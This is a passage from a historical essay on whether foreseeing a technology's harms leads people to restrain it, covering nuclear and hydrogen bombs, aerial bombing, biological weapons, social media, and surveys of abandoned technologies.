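That summer Szilard worked out that a mixture of uranium and graphite could probably sustain a chain reaction. He feared that Germany would get uranium from the Belgian Congo, and he drafted the letter of 2 August 1939 in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about the bomb. The government responded slowly and promised $6,000 for graphite and other materials. Early in 1940 Szilard wrote a paper on how to make a reactor work and asked the *Physical Review* to delay it. By his own account,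 he also told the government that he would publish unless it acted. He was now ready to give up the secrecy he had wanted as a way to keep the bomb from Hitler, in order to get an American bomb project moving.

American physicists agreed to censor themselves once the war had turned against France. From June 1940, a committee under the physicist Gregory Breit read papers on fission before publication and held back the sensitive ones. Fermi had already withheld a measurement showing that graphite absorbs very few neutrons. German scientists measured the absorption wrongly, gave up on graphite and relied on heavy water, of which they never had enough. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's figure might have changed the course of the war. The secrecy slowed the Germans but did not restrain the Americans, who used the same results to build reactors and bombs.

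Later writers disagree about how much Szilard achieved. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports Katja Grace's finding that his efforts had limited or ambiguous success at best, although they probably helped bring about the censorship of 1940. Toby Ord is more sceptical of secrecy in general, because Soviet spies got past even the wartime project's security.

### After Germany dropped out of the race

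If fear of Germany drove the scientists to build the atomic bomb, they should have stopped once Germany gave up its own. According to Holdren's *Retrospective*, only one scientist, the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat, left the project on moral grounds. Rotblat had joined the laboratory at Los Alamos so that the Allies could deter Hitler from using such a weapon. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his memoir, he recalls General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, saying at a dinner in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Late that year it became clear that the Germans had abandoned their bomb, and Rotblat left on Christmas Eve.

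Rotblat wondered why others with the same motive had stayed. The reason he heard most often was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some colleagues thought it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He thought most scientists had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let others decide how to use it. He was writing some 40 years later about people who had not made his choice, so his estimate of how many held each view may be unfair. But fear of a rival had clearly helped to start a project that continued after that fear had gone.

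The security rules also kept Rotblat's colleagues from learning why he left. The intelligence chief at Los Alamos forbade him to discuss his reasons, and he had to pretend he was leaving out of worry for his wife in Poland. Any colleagues who shared his doubts could not tell from his departure that he had acted on them.

Six months later, a group of scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by James Franck and including Szilard, warned the Secretary of War about a nuclear arms race. The Franck Report (1945) confirms that the main motive for starting the project had been the belief that Germany was working on a bomb. The report predicted that the new race would begin "not later than the morning after our first demonstration" unless governments agreed to prevent it. It estimated that other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union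 tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

The scientists wanted the United States to demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, before representatives of the United Nations, and then offer to give it up if others did too. They thought a surprise attack on Japan would make such an offer hard to believe. An agreement would also need inspectors, who could ration uranium ore or track every pound mined, because no country could "stake its whole existence on trust in other nations' signatures". They argued that only a lack of trust prevented an agreement, since every country would dread losing its cities. This is Harris's argument with verification added. According to Arms Control Wonk (2011), Secretary of War Henry Stimson and his advisers, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, found the report unpersuasive.

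### The Baruch Plan

By 1946 people had seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, so the harm was no longer only a prediction. On 14 June the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan for international control to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. He told the delegates that they had to make "a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams, 2005).

The plan grew out of a report that Oppenheimer and other consultants had written for the State Department. They thought inspections alone could not stop a country from cheating, so they wanted an international authority to own all the uranium and run every dangerous plant. It would spread its plants over several countries so that, if the system broke down, no country would be left with all of them. Baruch kept a weaker version of this authority and added swift punishment for violators, which no member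 of the Security Council could veto.

The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on who should give up what first. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would begin by allowing a survey of its uranium, while the United States kept its bombs until a later stage. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, said the Soviets had only two cards, their uranium and the state of their research, and the Americans wanted to see both before deciding whether to go on playing. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that countries destroy all atomic weapons within three months of a treaty coming into force, that each government punish its own violators, and that the veto stay. In December ten members of the commission voted for the American plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in practice blocked it.

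*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) concludes that several causes were each enough to make the plan for international control of atomic energy fail. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure the American government would have looked to the Soviet government like a threat to its survival. Many American officials thought the United States could stay ahead for years, and Groves compared the two countries' industries to a car and an oxcart. Stalin was already committed to building his own bomb and does not seem to have been much afraid of an arms race. Gromyko said 40 years later that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons". By mid-1946 both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda.

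The historical record is much better on the American side than on the Soviet one, and this is a single case, as Zaidi and Dafoe point out. Still, the case does not fit the Franck Report's view that only trust was missing. Leaders on both sides knew what the bomb could do, but each believed that having it was safer than doing without it, and the Americans were also reassured by their monopoly. The American stockpile grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 100 in 1949. The plan does show that fear of a new technology can make governments seriously discuss ideas they would normally dismiss as naive.

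### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

The Soviet atomic test of 1949 ended the American monopoly on atomic bombs and led some American officials and scientists to call for a far more powerful weapon, the hydrogen bomb. It uses an atomic bomb to ignite a form of hydrogen, and its designers can make it larger by adding more fuel. The Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers whether to begin an all-out effort to build one. On 30 October 1949 the eight advisers present, with Oppenheimer as chair, unanimously advised against it.

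The General Advisory Committee (1949) gave a determined effort to build the hydrogen bomb a better than even chance of success within five years. Six members, including Oppenheimer, argued in an annex that the bomb "might become a weapon of genocide", since its destructive power had no inherent limit. They thought an American effort would not deter the Russians from building one, and that the United States did not need to match them because it could retaliate just as effectively with its stock of atomic bombs. They also argued that the United States could set an example by declining to go ahead, and put some limit on how destructive war could become.

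These six wanted an unconditional promise never to build the weapon. Fermi and Rabi, the other two, called it "an evil thing considered in any light", but they wanted the president to invite other countries to make the same pledge. They thought Americans could probably detect a test by any country that broke the pledge, even without inspectors. Fermi, who had refused to take a 10% danger seriously in 1939, was proposing a ban ten years later whose most visible violation, a test, rivals could detect from a distance. Detection from a distance also made the 1963 ban on open-air nuclear tests possible.

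The advisers asked for less restraint than their language suggests. In the same report they recommended producing more nuclear material and developing atomic weapons for the battlefield. They believed the country's atomic weapons could substitute for the hydrogen bomb.

Others inside the government accepted many of the same facts but drew the opposite conclusion. An official paper on the "Super", printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, conceded that by 1956 the weapon might not greatly increase the area that American bombs could destroy, and said the United States would probably detect a first Soviet test. But it warned that the country would have to act vigorously at once to be reasonably sure of having the weapon as soon as the Russians might. On 31 January 1950, in his *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, President Truman announced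 that he had told the commission to continue work on all atomic weapons, "including the so-called hydrogen or superbomb". He cited the duty to defend the country against any possible aggressor, and said the work would go on until there was a satisfactory plan for international control. According to The New York Review of Books, in March he secretly ordered an all-out effort.

An official who was present later recalled that Truman asked his advisers only whether the Russians could build the hydrogen bomb. When they said yes, he replied that the United States had no choice. The committee had anticipated this concern and argued that a Soviet hydrogen bomb would not leave the United States defenceless. Truman may not have believed that, or he may have thought that voters and Congress would not. He could agree that the weapon was terrible and still decide to build it, because its destructive power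 made him unwilling to let the Soviet Union be the only country that had it.

The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a comparable one in November 1955. The advisers had underestimated the Soviet Union, thinking it far from certain that it would manage this within ten years. Soviet physicists had begun studying the weapon before Truman's decision. One of them, Andrei Sakharov, later wrote that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. If he was right, American restraint would not have persuaded the Soviet Union to hold back. Even so, holding back might not have been dangerous, because the United States could have waited for signs of a Soviet test while relying on its growing stock of atomic bombs.

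### Bombing from the air

Governments agreed to ban bombing from the air before anyone had an aircraft that could do it well. At the Hague peace conference of 1899, they promised not to drop projectiles or explosives from balloons, "or by other new methods of a similar nature". The ban lasted five years because the American delegate, William Crozier, had objected to a permanent one. He argued that balloons were so hard to steer that their bombs would fall on bystanders, but that better aircraft might one day shorten battles and save lives, so governments should remain free to use them.

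The Wright brothers flew in December 1903, four years after the first Hague conference banned dropping bombs from the air. The ban expired soon afterwards. In 1907 a second conference renewed it until the end of a third, which never met, so the ban has technically never expired again. But France, Germany, Japan and Russia did not sign the renewal, and it applied only to wars in which every country fighting had accepted it. An Italian pilot dropped small bombs on Ottoman troops in Libya in 1911. In the First World War, German airships and aeroplanes killed about 1,400 people in Britain.

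After that war many people feared bombing and, if anything, overestimated the danger. In November 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former and future prime minister, told the House of Commons that "the bomber will always get through". He added that the only defence was to kill the enemy's women and children faster than the enemy killed one's own. In 1937 British planners expected 600,000 deaths in the first 60 days of a war with Germany. German bombs and missiles killed about 60,000 British civilians in the whole of the Second World War.

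The conference that might have prevented this opened in Geneva in February 1932, with delegates from about 60 countries. France proposed handing the largest bombers over to the League of Nations. President Herbert Hoover proposed abolishing all bombers, and in July the delegates agreed in principle to prohibit air attacks on civilians. But they could not agree on the details:

- Airliners could be turned into bombers, so a country with a large civil fleet could rearm within weeks. To close this gap, governments would have had to put civil aviation under international control as well.
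- Britain wanted to keep the right to bomb for "police purposes" in remote regions, as it did in Iraq and on the north-west frontier of India.
- France wanted guarantees of its security before it disarmed, while Germany demanded equal rights to arms at once.

Hitler took Germany out of the conference in October 1933, and the talks had collapsed by the summer of 1934. That July, Britain announced a large expansion of its air force.

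Zaidi and Dafoe consider the attempts to control aviation the next best comparison to those on atomic energy. Both failed in similar ways, because people valued the peaceful uses and could not easily separate them from the military ones. The mathematician John von Neumann made this a general argument in 1955. He wrote that helpful and dangerous techniques are neighbours in every field, and that it is "never possible to separate the lions from the lambs" (quoted in Clancy, 2024, *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*). He thought that secrecy could keep military science apart from open science for about five years at most. His argument describes the problem of the airliner well, but "never" is too strong, since governments later managed to ban some uses of a technology while keeping others.

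On 1 September 1939 President Roosevelt made a last attempt to limit bombing by asking the countries at war to promise not to bomb civilians in undefended cities. Britain, France and Germany shared a fear of such bombing, and all accepted if their enemies did the same, but the agreement was not enforceable. Germany bombed Warsaw that month. Britain and Germany mostly spared each other's cities until May 1940, when Germany bombed Rotterdam and Britain began raids on the Ruhr. Each government could then say the other had broken the condition first.

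### Biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and destroy its stocks. He did so partly because advisers such as the biologist Matthew Meselson had warned that American research would show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. But the country lost little by giving up biological weapons. Germs act slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the side that uses them, and the United States already had nuclear weapons for retaliation.

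The American decision helped bring about the Biological Weapons Convention, which governments signed in April 1972. It bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, and came into force in 1975. It has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviets refused inspections on their territory, and the Americans accepted this because they thought the weapons had little military value and so nobody would gain much by cheating.

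In the early 1970s Soviet leaders set up Biopreparat, a network of laboratories and factories disguised as makers of civilian medicines. The wider biological weapons programme came to employ tens of thousands of people. They grew smallpox virus by the ton and used the new methods of genetic engineering to make germs that resisted antibiotics. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed tainted meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after one of its directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

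Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head until he left for the United States, later wrote that he and his colleagues had been sure the Americans were cheating too. If they did believe this, the United States had failed to convince its rival that it had given up biological weapons, because it had no accepted way to prove it. But Alibek may have been repeating an excuse, and some officials probably wanted the weapons whatever the Americans did. Inspections would have helped in either case, because they could have reassured officials who sincerely suspected the Americans and made it harder for the others to hide their work.

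The convention still achieved a good deal. The United States destroyed its stocks, and almost every country has since joined. No government openly claims a right to biological weapons, so any government that makes them must do so in secret and cannot easily train an army to use them or threaten an enemy with them. The convention also gave Britain and the United States a legal basis for demanding visits to Soviet laboratories once they had evidence. Nobody knows how many countries would have built biological weapons without it, and the weapons' poor military value may explain much of the restraint. Iraq, which had signed but not ratified the convention, thought such weapons would be useful and built up an arsenal in the 1980s despite wide support for the ban.

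### Social media

Harris uses social media as an example of a warning that people did not act on. In 2013 he circulated a presentation inside Google urging the company to respect its users' attention. In his TED talk he says people first doubted the harm, then wondered whether it was just another moral panic, and finally decided it was inevitable. A company that made its product less absorbing risked losing users to one that did not, so companies had a reason to ignore him even without a foreign enemy.

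The harm was also harder to see than that of an explosion, because a teenager may sleep badly and feel worse about her body for many reasons. Some of the companies' own staff did find signs of damage. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, released internal documents, including a slide stating that Instagram made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. The company replied that the figure applied only to girls who already reported such problems, and that on most other issues more of the teenagers surveyed said Instagram had helped than said it had hurt.

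Researchers still disagree about how large the harm is. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt blames smartphones and social media for much of the rise in teenage depression since about 2012. In a 2019 correlational study, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the differences in well-being between adolescents. Before the 2018 American elections, economists ran an experiment in which they paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks, which made them happier by about 0.09 standard deviations, a small improvement. The experiment doesn't test Haidt's argument about a whole generation moving its social life online, because it measures only the effect of one person leaving while her friends stay.

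That difference also helps to explain why people keep using a product they dislike. The economist Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked American students how much they would need to be paid to give up TikTok for four weeks while others stayed on it. The average answer was about $59. But students were willing to pay an average of about $28 to have everyone at their university, including themselves, taken off TikTok. Many of them wanted to be rid of it, but not to be the only ones without it. These students fit Harris's picture unusually well because they could all gain by leaving together, but they still needed somebody to organise it, and the companies had no reason to.

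The early warning did not hold the companies back. Slow regulation was a reasonable response to weak evidence if the harm turns out to be small, but a damaging delay if it is large.

### Three kinds of failure

Warnings failed in these cases for different reasons, which call for different remedies.

Some warnings failed because people did not believe them. British physicists thought Szilard's chain reaction impossible in 1935, Fermi thought it unlikely in 1939, and many parents and politicians dismissed early complaints about social media as a moral panic. These failures do not contradict Harris's claim, because he never said that people act on dangers they do not see. Better evidence can overcome disbelief, but it may come too late.

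Others believed the warning but could not agree on a response or coordinate one. Delegates at Geneva in 1932 agreed that bombing was terrible, but not on what to do about airliners, colonies and German equality. The students who wished TikTok did not exist had a simpler problem, since they had no terms to dispute and no rival to fear. More vivid warnings do little for such groups, who need inspectors, a fair order of concessions, or someone with the authority to make everyone act at once.

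Others believed the warning and raced to build the technology because of it. Szilard feared the atomic bomb in 1939 and Truman feared the hydrogen bomb in 1950, and their fear made each more anxious to have the weapon before an enemy did. This outcome is the strongest evidence against Harris's claim, because seeing the danger more clearly made restraint less likely. Believing that a rival will go ahead is enough to start a race, even if the belief is wrong, as was the fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb first.

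Most real failures combine these three. Joliot doubted both that a bomb was near and that others would keep the pact. American officials in 1946 feared the bomb but did not believe the Soviets could build one soon. The Soviet biologists seem to have raced against an American programme that no longer existed. The Hague ban of 1899 fits none of the three, because the governments that signed it had never meant to give up a weapon that worked.

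## What surveys of abandoned technologies show about causes

The hydrogen bomb and the ozone treaty are famous because so much depended on them, so they may not be typical. Two research projects have gathered less familiar examples of technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built. If foreseeing harm often leads people to hold back a technology, it should be a common cause in these examples.

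### Maas's 160 candidates

Matthijs Maas, the legal scholar who wrote *Paths Untaken*, has listed about 160 "candidate cases" of technologies that governments, companies or inventors left alone, though he warns that many need much more investigation. His essay on Verfassungsblog mentions about 20 of them. Most have one obvious explanation and another that fits nearly as well.

| Main cause | Example | Another explanation |
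|---|---|---|
| Foreseen risk | The United States dropped a cruise missile driven by an unshielded nuclear reactor | Ballistic missiles were faster and harder to stop |
| Treaty | The United States stopped seeding clouds to flood enemy supply routes in the Vietnam War | Newspapers exposed the programme years before the treaty |
| Cost | The United States gave up nuclear-powered aircraft | Engineers also feared a crash |
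| Doubts about feasibility | The American defense research agency DARPA ended a ten-year programme to build "machines that think" | It wanted the money for more practical computing |
| Bureaucratic conflict | Soviet leaders refused to build OGAS, a national computer network | It would have been very expensive |
| Taste | American drivers came to see petrol cars as more masculine than electric ones | The batteries of the time gave a short range |

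Only the missile looks much like what Harris describes, and even then the Air Force had a good substitute for it. Maas credits treaties with ending the cloud seeding, but the Americans stopped in 1972, five years before governments signed the treaty against such methods. The treaty may have kept the Americans from starting again.

Some of the delays on the list involved no restraint. People wove cloth for about five thousand years before an Englishman invented the flying shuttle in 1733, and nobody had decided to do without it. English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned the mills.

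Countries that gave up nuclear weapons are the largest group of cases. By Maas's count, governments considered or began between 31 and 38 programmes and abandoned most of them. Sweden, for example, could have built a bomb by the late 1950s but formally gave up the idea in 1968. Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, gives several reasons. A small arsenal would have deterred little and might have drawn Sweden into a war. The ruling Social Democrats wanted the money for the welfare state, and voters had turned against the bomb, so going ahead would have split the party. Harrison estimates that protest raised the chance of abandonment by 1 to 15 percentage points. Harrison has taken part in protests against AI and based this personal judgement on a few hours' reading per case, but even this estimate implies that other causes mattered more.

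Maas is also cautious about motives. He finds real concern about risk, treaties, reputation or public pressure in only "a few cases", and political instability, infighting or diplomatic haggling in others. He still concludes that the record of restraint is better than one would expect if governments pursued only their interests. If he is right, that is good news for anyone who wants restraint, but it gives little support to the idea that foresight produces it, because a government can drop a weapon over infighting without having foreseen any harm from it.

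### Three technologies that AI Impacts studied

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, collects a narrower set of cases in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. In each case, someone could have expected to gain a great deal from a technology but held back because it would have harmed other people. These criteria exclude technologies that did not work or were not worth the money, so the cases are a better response to Barnett and colleagues than Maas's list is. Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, had completed three studies by 2023.

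The first, AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), is about geoengineering, particularly spraying fine particles into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight. Heninger estimates that this would cost $1 billion to $10 billion a year and prevent $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year in climate damage by mid-century. Side effects such as weaker solar power and poorer harvests might cost another $100 billion. No government has tried it, and researchers had to abandon both outdoor experiments they planned after 2010. Opponents fear that it would shift rainfall and that governments would stop cutting emissions. None of these harms has occurred, so foresight has played a larger part here than in most cases.

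Protest helped stop at least one of the two experiments. A Harvard team wanted to test its balloon over northern Sweden in 2021, without releasing any particles. Swedish environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents the region's Indigenous people, objected, and about a month later the project's advisers put the flight on hold. Harvard ended the project in 2024. Harrison thinks the protest made the cancellation 30 to 60 percentage points more likely. He thinks protest contributed less to the end of a British experiment in 2012, whose lead scientist blamed a conflict of interest over a patent.

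Heninger considers the risks of geoengineering much smaller than those of continued warming. *A Fate Worse Than Warming?* (Tang and Kemp, 2024) gives more weight to the possibility of catastrophe. For instance, if a war or an economic collapse interrupted the spraying, the warming it had masked would return within years. If that risk is large, the world has lost much less by holding back than Heninger's estimate of trillions suggests, and may have gained. The restraint may also be ending. The Carnegie Endowment's *Geoengineering* (2025) describes growing interest in using these methods in an emergency, and in 2025 a British government agency agreed to fund small outdoor experiments.

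Nuclear power, the subject of the second study, never met such thorough resistance. Italy banned it while France built dozens of reactors, and American regulators allowed it but made it expensive. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* puts the loss at $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year, since coal smoke kills people who would have lived if reactors had been used instead. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, AI Impacts' summary of all three studies, puts the cost to some countries at tens of billions of dollars a year and attributes a tenfold rise in the cost of building American plants to safety rules. Rules can't be the whole explanation, because American utilities were already cancelling reactors in the mid-1970s, when demand for electricity grew more slowly than they had expected and borrowing became more expensive.

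The third study, also titled *Resisted Technological Temptation* (AI Impacts, 2023), is about human challenge trials, in which doctors give volunteers an experimental vaccine and then deliberately expose them to the disease. In an ordinary trial, researchers have to wait until enough people happen to catch it. During the Covid-19 pandemic, 38,000 people from 166 countries offered to take part in challenge trials, but researchers ran the first one only after regulators had approved several vaccines. Heninger estimates that earlier trials could have brought the vaccines forward by two months.

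His estimates of what those two months were worth depend heavily on the method. Spreading the pandemic's losses in the United States evenly over 25 months gives a saving of $0.8 trillion to $1.8 trillion and about 100,000 American lives. Comparing monthly deaths before and after vaccines became common gives only about 20,000 lives. Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* cites a study with a wider range, in which challenge trials would have saved one to eight months and 720,000 to 5,760,000 years of life, or 720,000 years for each month saved.

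Some doctors doubt that the trials would have helped at all. In Gavi's *Mixed Lessons from Intentionally Infecting People with Covid-19*, Kirsten Lyke of the University of Maryland points out that the disease was common enough for ordinary trials with 30,000 to 40,000 people per vaccine. Factories might also have been unable to make the vaccines two months sooner.

### Who would have gained

AI Impacts' main doubt about its own cases is that the world as a whole would have gained hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars, but there may have been no decision-maker who could collect that value.

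| Technology | Estimated value forgone | What a single party might have gained |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century | About $10 billion a year for a large country |
| Nuclear power | $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year | Cheaper electricity for utilities, but much of the benefit would have been cleaner air for everyone |
| Challenge trials for Covid-19 | Trillions of dollars and at least hundreds of thousands of lives | Perhaps billions of dollars in extra profit for a vaccine maker |

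A president would need little foresight to decline to spray the stratosphere for a gain of $10 billion a year. That gain is less than 0.05% of the American economy, and a president who started spraying would be blamed for every drought that followed, anywhere in the world. Coastal cities could protect themselves with levees for the same money or less, and oil companies might lose customers because of the spraying.

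The vaccine makers' case is harder to judge. Heninger thinks that Pfizer or Moderna could probably have made billions more by finishing two months earlier. The summary of his studies treats this gain as less certain, because demand for vaccines was not changing quickly and the companies would have sold the doses anyway. AI Impacts concludes that the temptation in these cases could have been closer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion. If so, the cases show people passing up a modest gain rather than a very large one.

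### Norms, accidents and one-sided blame

According to AI Impacts, scientists play a large role in deciding what others may do. For three decades, the small profession of climate research considered it disreputable to write about geoengineering. Journals were publishing one or two papers on it a year when Paul Crutzen, who had shared a Nobel prize for work on the ozone layer, broke the norm in 2006 with an essay arguing for research. By 2009, they were publishing more than 50 a year.

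The norm did not disappear altogether. According to AI Impacts, most climate scientists still opposed geoengineering in 2023, and funding agencies took their advice. This also created a deadlock that is hard to break, because governments will not use a method until experiments have shown it is safe, and opponents block the experiments partly because its safety has not been shown.

Past accidents and abuses matter more in the other two studies. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl disaster, and Germany decided to close its reactors in 2011, after the Fukushima disaster. Foresight played a larger role in 1964, when a Californian utility abandoned its plan for a reactor at Bodega Bay, near the San Andreas fault, because of the earthquake risk. Medical trials were restricted after people had been harmed. Researchers in New York had infected disabled children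 at the Willowbrook school with hepatitis, and others in Alabama had left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. Congress responded in 1974 with a law that required ethics boards to review medical research.

People still cite these events decades later, but AI Impacts can't tell how much the events caused the opposition. An opponent of nuclear power would mention Fukushima whether it had changed her mind or given her a good example. The timing of votes is better evidence. German and Italian voters had heard predictions of reactor accidents for years, but the decisive votes came only after an accident, within months in Germany and about a year and a half later in Italy.

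Regulators then kept the restraint going. An ethics board that approves a trial in which a volunteer dies will face a scandal. If the trial produces a vaccine, the researchers get the credit. If the board rejects a trial that would have saved thousands, hardly anyone will know. AI Impacts adds that researchers in the United States cannot appeal a board's decision. Such a board gives the bad prognosis priority over the good one, much as Jonas recommended, but its members can do so just to stay out of trouble, without imagining future generations or feeling any special fear.

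This matters for Harris's argument because it means a technology can be held back without a widely shared vision of disaster. Somebody has to foresee or suffer the harm once and persuade a legislature to set up the board. After that, the restraint can last even if most people stop thinking about the danger, or if many of them want the technology, as the 38,000 volunteers did. But it works best inside one country. A Russian or Chinese company does not answer to an American ethics board, and both countries approved Covid-19 vaccines before the West did. In AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, Heninger replies that those vaccines were less effective because the best medical research stayed in the West. He argues that strict rules in the leading country can stall an industry everywhere, since inventors cluster in a few places and do not simply move when a government makes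 their work difficult. He notes that nuclear engineers still mostly build types of reactor that date from before 1970.

### What the lists miss and what they wrongly include

Maas thinks historians underestimate how often governments have held back from building weapons, because people remember the weapons that were built and the treaties that failed, while unbuilt weapons leave few records, if any. Edward Teller's plan for a 10-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, is little known today but would be widely known if he had built it.

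Historians may also notice a government's decision to drop a weapon but misread it. They can easily assume that the weapon could never have worked, and that the government would have raced to build it if it had been feasible. Other cases remain unknown because governments kept them secret.

The opposite error is to count failures as restraint. Maas lists Project Excalibur, an American plan to shoot down missiles with X-ray lasers powered by nuclear explosions, among the weapons abandoned because of risk and treaty commitments. But the tests never showed that such a laser could work as a weapon. He also includes Project West Ford, for which the United States put hundreds of millions of copper needles into orbit in 1963 to reflect radio signals. It did so despite protests from astronomers, and communications satellites soon made the needles unnecessary. Officials have a reason to encourage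 this mistake, because saying they gave up a project as too dangerous sounds better than admitting they spent money on something that did not work. A government can also announce that it has given up a weapon and keep making it, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons.

Adding more cases can't correct either error, because all these researchers went looking for restraint. AI Impacts found its examples by brainstorming and asking around, and Harrison looked for technologies that had faced protests. If a quarter of Maas's 160 candidates turned out to be real, there would be 40 cases of restraint. Restraint would then be common if people had seriously feared 100 technologies, but rare if they had feared 4,000.

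A fairer survey would list every technology that scientists publicly called dangerous in, say, 1960 or 1975, and record what happened to each, including the ones that went ahead without trouble. The list would include recombinant DNA and many technologies that nobody now remembers fearing. Neither Maas nor AI Impacts has conducted such a survey, so their collections show that restraint is possible and what can cause it, but not how likely it is.

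### Von Neumann, Dafoe and the pressure of competition

Von Neumann (1955), in *Can we survive technology?*, thought that trying to hold back particular technologies was hopeless. He argued that since the eighteenth century, faster machines and communications had mostly let people do things over a larger area, and there had always been more room to expand into. Now, he thought, weapons and industry were reaching the scale of the whole planet, and the room had run out. Banning the worst inventions would not solve this, in his view, because the sciences behind them were so closely connected that only "a total elimination of all technological progress" would be enough in the long run.

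Von Neumann thought people could get through the danger by making a long series of "small, correct decisions", according to a passage in *John von Neumann on how to safely progress with technology*. This allows for some restraint, but not for a single decision to take another path.

Von Neumann expected nuclear reactors to transform the supply of energy and thought people would be deliberately changing the climate within a few decades. Seventy years later, these are two of AI Impacts' three examples of technologies that people held back, and people did so without stopping all scientific progress. He could reply that he was writing about the long run and that 70 years is too short, but he would then have to say what period he meant.

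Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, has a more careful version of the theory, which he calls military–economic adaptationism. It describes a process like natural selection. States, companies and societies make varied choices about technology for many reasons, but those that turn down something powerful tend either to lose wars, markets or people to those that adopt it, or to copy their rivals in time to survive. Eventually the powerful technology is everywhere, even if many people disliked it at every stage. Dafoe thinks this pressure shows mainly across continents and over centuries, and that a historian who studies one town or one decade will find people making real choices.

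There is good evidence that competition between states speeds up the adoption of technology. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, argue that this happens because leaders fear attack or coercion. Most countries get most of their technology from abroad, so this competition matters a great deal for how inventions spread. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) says that England failed to meaningfully slow the spread of its industrial machines to other countries. But England was trying to keep a profitable technology for itself. It had no agreement with France and the United States that the machines were too dangerous to use, so its failure is little evidence of whether such an agreement could have held.

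Japan under the shoguns and the Ottoman Empire are better examples for Dafoe's argument. Harrison recounts that Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, uses both in his book *The Coming Wave* to argue that containment eventually fails. The Ottomans did without a printing press until 1727, and Japan shut out most foreign influence for well over two centuries before outside pressure forced it open. Harrison accepts that containment may fail in the long run, but asks how long that takes. A delay of 200 years would satisfy almost everyone who wants to hold back a technology today. Heninger at AI Impacts puts most known global pauses at about 50 years.

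There would be strong reason to doubt the theory if several rivals knew that a technology would quickly give its owner a large military or economic lead, could all afford it, and still all did without it for generations. The theory also predicts that countries that refuse a useful technology will either fall behind those that accept it or change their minds.

Nuclear power does not fit this second prediction well. France has made most of its electricity in reactors since the 1980s and has not pulled far ahead of Italy or Germany. A defender of the theory could reply that the advantage was too small to matter. That is probably true, but he should have been able to predict it in 1975. The evidence from nuclear weapons is more mixed. Sweden has come to no obvious harm without them, although it relied for decades on the protection of other countries' armies. Ukraine agreed in 1994 to give up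 the Soviet warheads on its territory, and Russia invaded it in 2014 and again in 2022. Ukraine had never had full control of those warheads, so keeping them might not have protected it. But other governments have concluded, as Dafoe's theory would predict, that it is dangerous to be the one that disarms.

No case in either collection is a clear counterexample to the theory. The technologies that people gave up had modest benefits for any single owner, good substitutes, or doubtful prospects of working. Dafoe would predict this pattern, but it would also appear if no one had yet made a determined attempt to stop a technology with an overwhelming advantage.

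### Useful things that fear has stopped

If AI Impacts is even roughly right about reactors and vaccine trials, a great many people have died because fear kept useful technologies from them. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thinks restraint usually does such harm. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), he argues that the world would have been better off without restraints on nuclear energy, genetic engineering and inventive forms of finance, even with "a few more accidents". But accidents are not always few, since inventive finance did a good deal to bring about the crash of 2008.

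Hanson also suggests, more generally, that earlier generations might well have voted against our world if they could have foreseen it. A pious farmer in 1700 might have been horrified to see empty churches, small families and huge cities full of strangers. People like him had no such vote, and most people alive today are glad they didn't. *No One Rules The World* rejects the comfortable belief that changes as large as the farming and industrial revolutions could not have happened unless most people wanted them. *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* similarly argues that chatbots gave people a sudden look at a strange future, which frightened them into supporting regulation.

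Hanson and Harris both expect people who see the future clearly to try to stop it. They disagree about whether that would be good and what it would take. Hanson argues, in a passage quoted in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, that preventing deep changes over centuries would take far stronger and more intrusive coordination than preventing a few particular disasters.

It is hard to know how the farmer would have voted. He had probably buried some of his own children, so he might have noticed the churches less than the fact that nearly all the children lived. A deeper problem is that our approval of this world is poor evidence that he would have been wrong, because we learned our values from it. People who grew up in almost any future would probably approve of it too, including futures that we would have good reason to prevent. Hanson's argument also doesn't apply to a technology that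 kills everyone, because nobody would be left to approve.

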